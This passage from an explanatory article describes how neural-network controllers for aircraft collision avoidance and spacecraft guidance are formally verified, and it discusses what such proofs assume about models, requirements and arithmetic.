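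The developers also used many small networks, as the F-15 team had, with one for each of the 45 combinations of the previous advisory and a range of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns of on and off, so Reluplex could be useful only if it skipped nearly all of them. The researchers could check the behaviour directly, for example whether the network would ever advise "clear of conflict" with another aircraft straight ahead and approaching. Checking such a rule does not use the lookup table, so unlike Zakrzewski's comparison, it can expose a fault that the network inherited from the table.

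Engineers still want to compare the networks with the tables as well. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a guide to the company's own software, aims to show that the 45 networks reliably reproduce the tables' predictions. One step uses an adaptive mesh, a grid whose cells vary in size, to examine a network. The guide also warns that interpolating incorrectly between the table's entries can lead to collisions, so the table is not quite as transparent as the comparison with networks suggests.

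Verification programs now compete on shared problems in an international contest, VNN-COMP, which includes ACAS Xu networks. In 2022 the contest also used VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The difficulty depends on the range of inputs a proof must cover as well as the size of the network. A question about ACAS Xu can cover a large part of everything the system might encounter, whereas the questions about VGG-16 concerned small changes to particular pictures, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them. A proof about one picture and its small variations does not cover other pictures, which still have to be tested.

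*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* applies a verifier called Venus to two systems that Boeing developed. For each safety condition, Venus either confirmed the circumstances in which the system operates safely or generated a counterexample, a specific input that engineers can run, study and add to the training data. This makes a counterexample much more useful than a Lipschitz bound that is too large.

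### Whole regions of starting states

All of these proofs concern one output at a time. In a control loop, engineers want to know where the vehicle can end up if it starts anywhere in a given region, which is called *reachability analysis*. The obvious method encloses the possible states in a box, calculates a box that contains every state one step later, and repeats, but the boxes grow even when the set of states does not. If a step turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides 1.41 times as long. After ten such steps the sides are 32 times too long, and the calculation can no longer rule out anything of interest.

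Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, keep the boxes out of the calculation until the end. Their method, for spacecraft controllers with frozen weights, works like this:

1. They insert the network into the spacecraft's equations of motion, so that each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory.
2. They follow a whole neighbourhood of starting states at once. In place of each number, the computer carries a *Taylor polynomial*, a formula that approximates how the number depends on small changes in the starting state.
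3. They use these formulas to express the event that matters, such as the closest approach to a target, in terms of the starting state.
4. They calculate limits on that final formula over the region, and add an allowance for the terms that the polynomial leaves out.
5. If the allowance is too large, they split the region in half and start again with a new polynomial for each half.

The fourth step is simple once every change in the starting state runs from −1 to 1. No term can then exceed its coefficient in absolute value, so the range lies within the constant term plus or minus the sum of the other coefficients' absolute values. This estimate can be too wide. For x² − x, it gives −2 to 2, while the true range is −0.25 to 2. Splitting the region at zero narrows the estimate to −0.5 to 2. Splitting also makes the polynomials more accurate. With terms up to the fourth power, halving a region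 reduces the limit on the omitted part by a factor of 32.

In Evans and Armellin's first case, a spacecraft starts roughly 700 metres from a target in orbit and has to meet it. The network has four inputs, for position and velocity in two directions, and five hidden layers of 32 units. The program divided a 110-by-300-metre area of starting positions into 35 parts. In 30 of them, covering 92.2 percent of the area, every trajectory came close enough to the target. The other five lay at the far edge of the area. They are not necessarily unsafe, because an overestimate could account for some of the excess distance from the target, but an operator would have good reason to avoid them or split them further.

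The network performed poorly in the second case, a 1,114-day journey from Earth to Mars. It had seven inputs and five hidden layers of 64 units. The starting position could vary by up to 125,000 kilometres in two directions and 25,000 in the third, and the spacecraft had to arrive near Mars at no more than about 326 metres per second relative to the planet. The program had to divide the range of starting positions into 478 parts. In two directions, even the smallest deviation from the planned starting point put the spacecraft in a part where the calculated speed exceeded the limit. Evans and Armellin write that one could argue the controller is inadequate and might need retraining. Black-box simulation could also have found arrivals that were too fast, but a map of where they begin is far more helpful to someone deciding what to do about them.

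The analysis covers less than the word "sample-free" might suggest. Both cases varied only the starting position, so they give no limits for a spacecraft that starts with the wrong velocity. The allowance for the omitted terms is an estimate, which the program calculates by assuming that the coefficients will keep shrinking at the same rate from one power to the next. If their sizes are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, it predicts 0.0001 for the next. That is reasonable for smooth motion in a small region, but the next term could be larger. Zakrzewski's bound does not depend on such an assumption. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), a summary of the same line of work, refers to a "validated safety certificate", which is a stronger claim than this step can support.

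Random simulation leaves the points between samples unexamined, as ESA says, but a large random sample puts a statistical bound on how often failures occur, and the method works with any controller that engineers can simulate. Evans and Armellin go further than ESA and call random simulation unsuitable for verifying safety, but their own method needs a smooth controller. They used networks whose units compute sines. A ReLU has a corner at zero, where a Taylor polynomial breaks down, whereas Reluplex depends on those corners. Anyone who wants a proof therefore has to consider the verification method before choosing the network's units, which a black-box tester doesn't have to do.

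### What the proofs take for granted

Zakrzewski's method could have shown that the F-15's frozen network agreed with the wind-tunnel tables at every permitted speed, altitude and surface position. That proof would have been valid even though the tables were for an aircraft with square nozzles. The errors add up, so if a network is within 0.01 of its table everywhere, and the table is within 0.05 of the aircraft, the network is within 0.06 of the aircraft. The first figure can be calculated from the weights, but the second can only come from measurements of the aircraft.

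Engineers can allow for some model error in a proof. For the fuel gauge, Zakrzewski suggests widening the limits on sensor noise until they also cover the difference between the simulated and actual readings. With a network constant of 4, each 0.001 added to the limits reduces accuracy by up to 0.004, so this works for small model errors but soon becomes useless for large ones. It also requires knowing how wrong the model might be. The spacecraft analysis has no such margin. Its equations assume that the network always receives the exact state and that the engine follows the network's commands exactly.

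The requirement can be wrong as well. In the rendezvous case, Evans and Armellin wanted the spacecraft to come within 5 metres of the target at a relative speed of no more than 0.01 metres per second. They combined the two limits into one score,

L = ½(r²/5² + v²/0.01²)

where r is the distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and they accepted any score up to 1. A spacecraft exactly at both limits scores 1. So does one that stops dead 7.07 metres away. If the docking equipment could reach only 5 metres, the analysis could classify a region as safe although every spacecraft starting in it would miss. For the Mars case, they took the highest arrival speed among 10,000 random trajectories from an optimal controller and added 10 percent. That is a sensible standard for comparing controllers, but it was not derived from what a spacecraft needs in order to be captured by Mars.

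The bounds also assume exact arithmetic and a true tanh curve, while the F-15 software used a digital approximation. If the approximation is never wrong by more than δ, engineers can allow for it by adding δ Σᵢ |vᵢ| to the limit on the error. For ten hidden units with output weights of 0.5 and a δ of 0.0001, this adds only 0.0005, but engineers still have to calculate it. They get the value of δ by testing the tanh routine on the actual processor.
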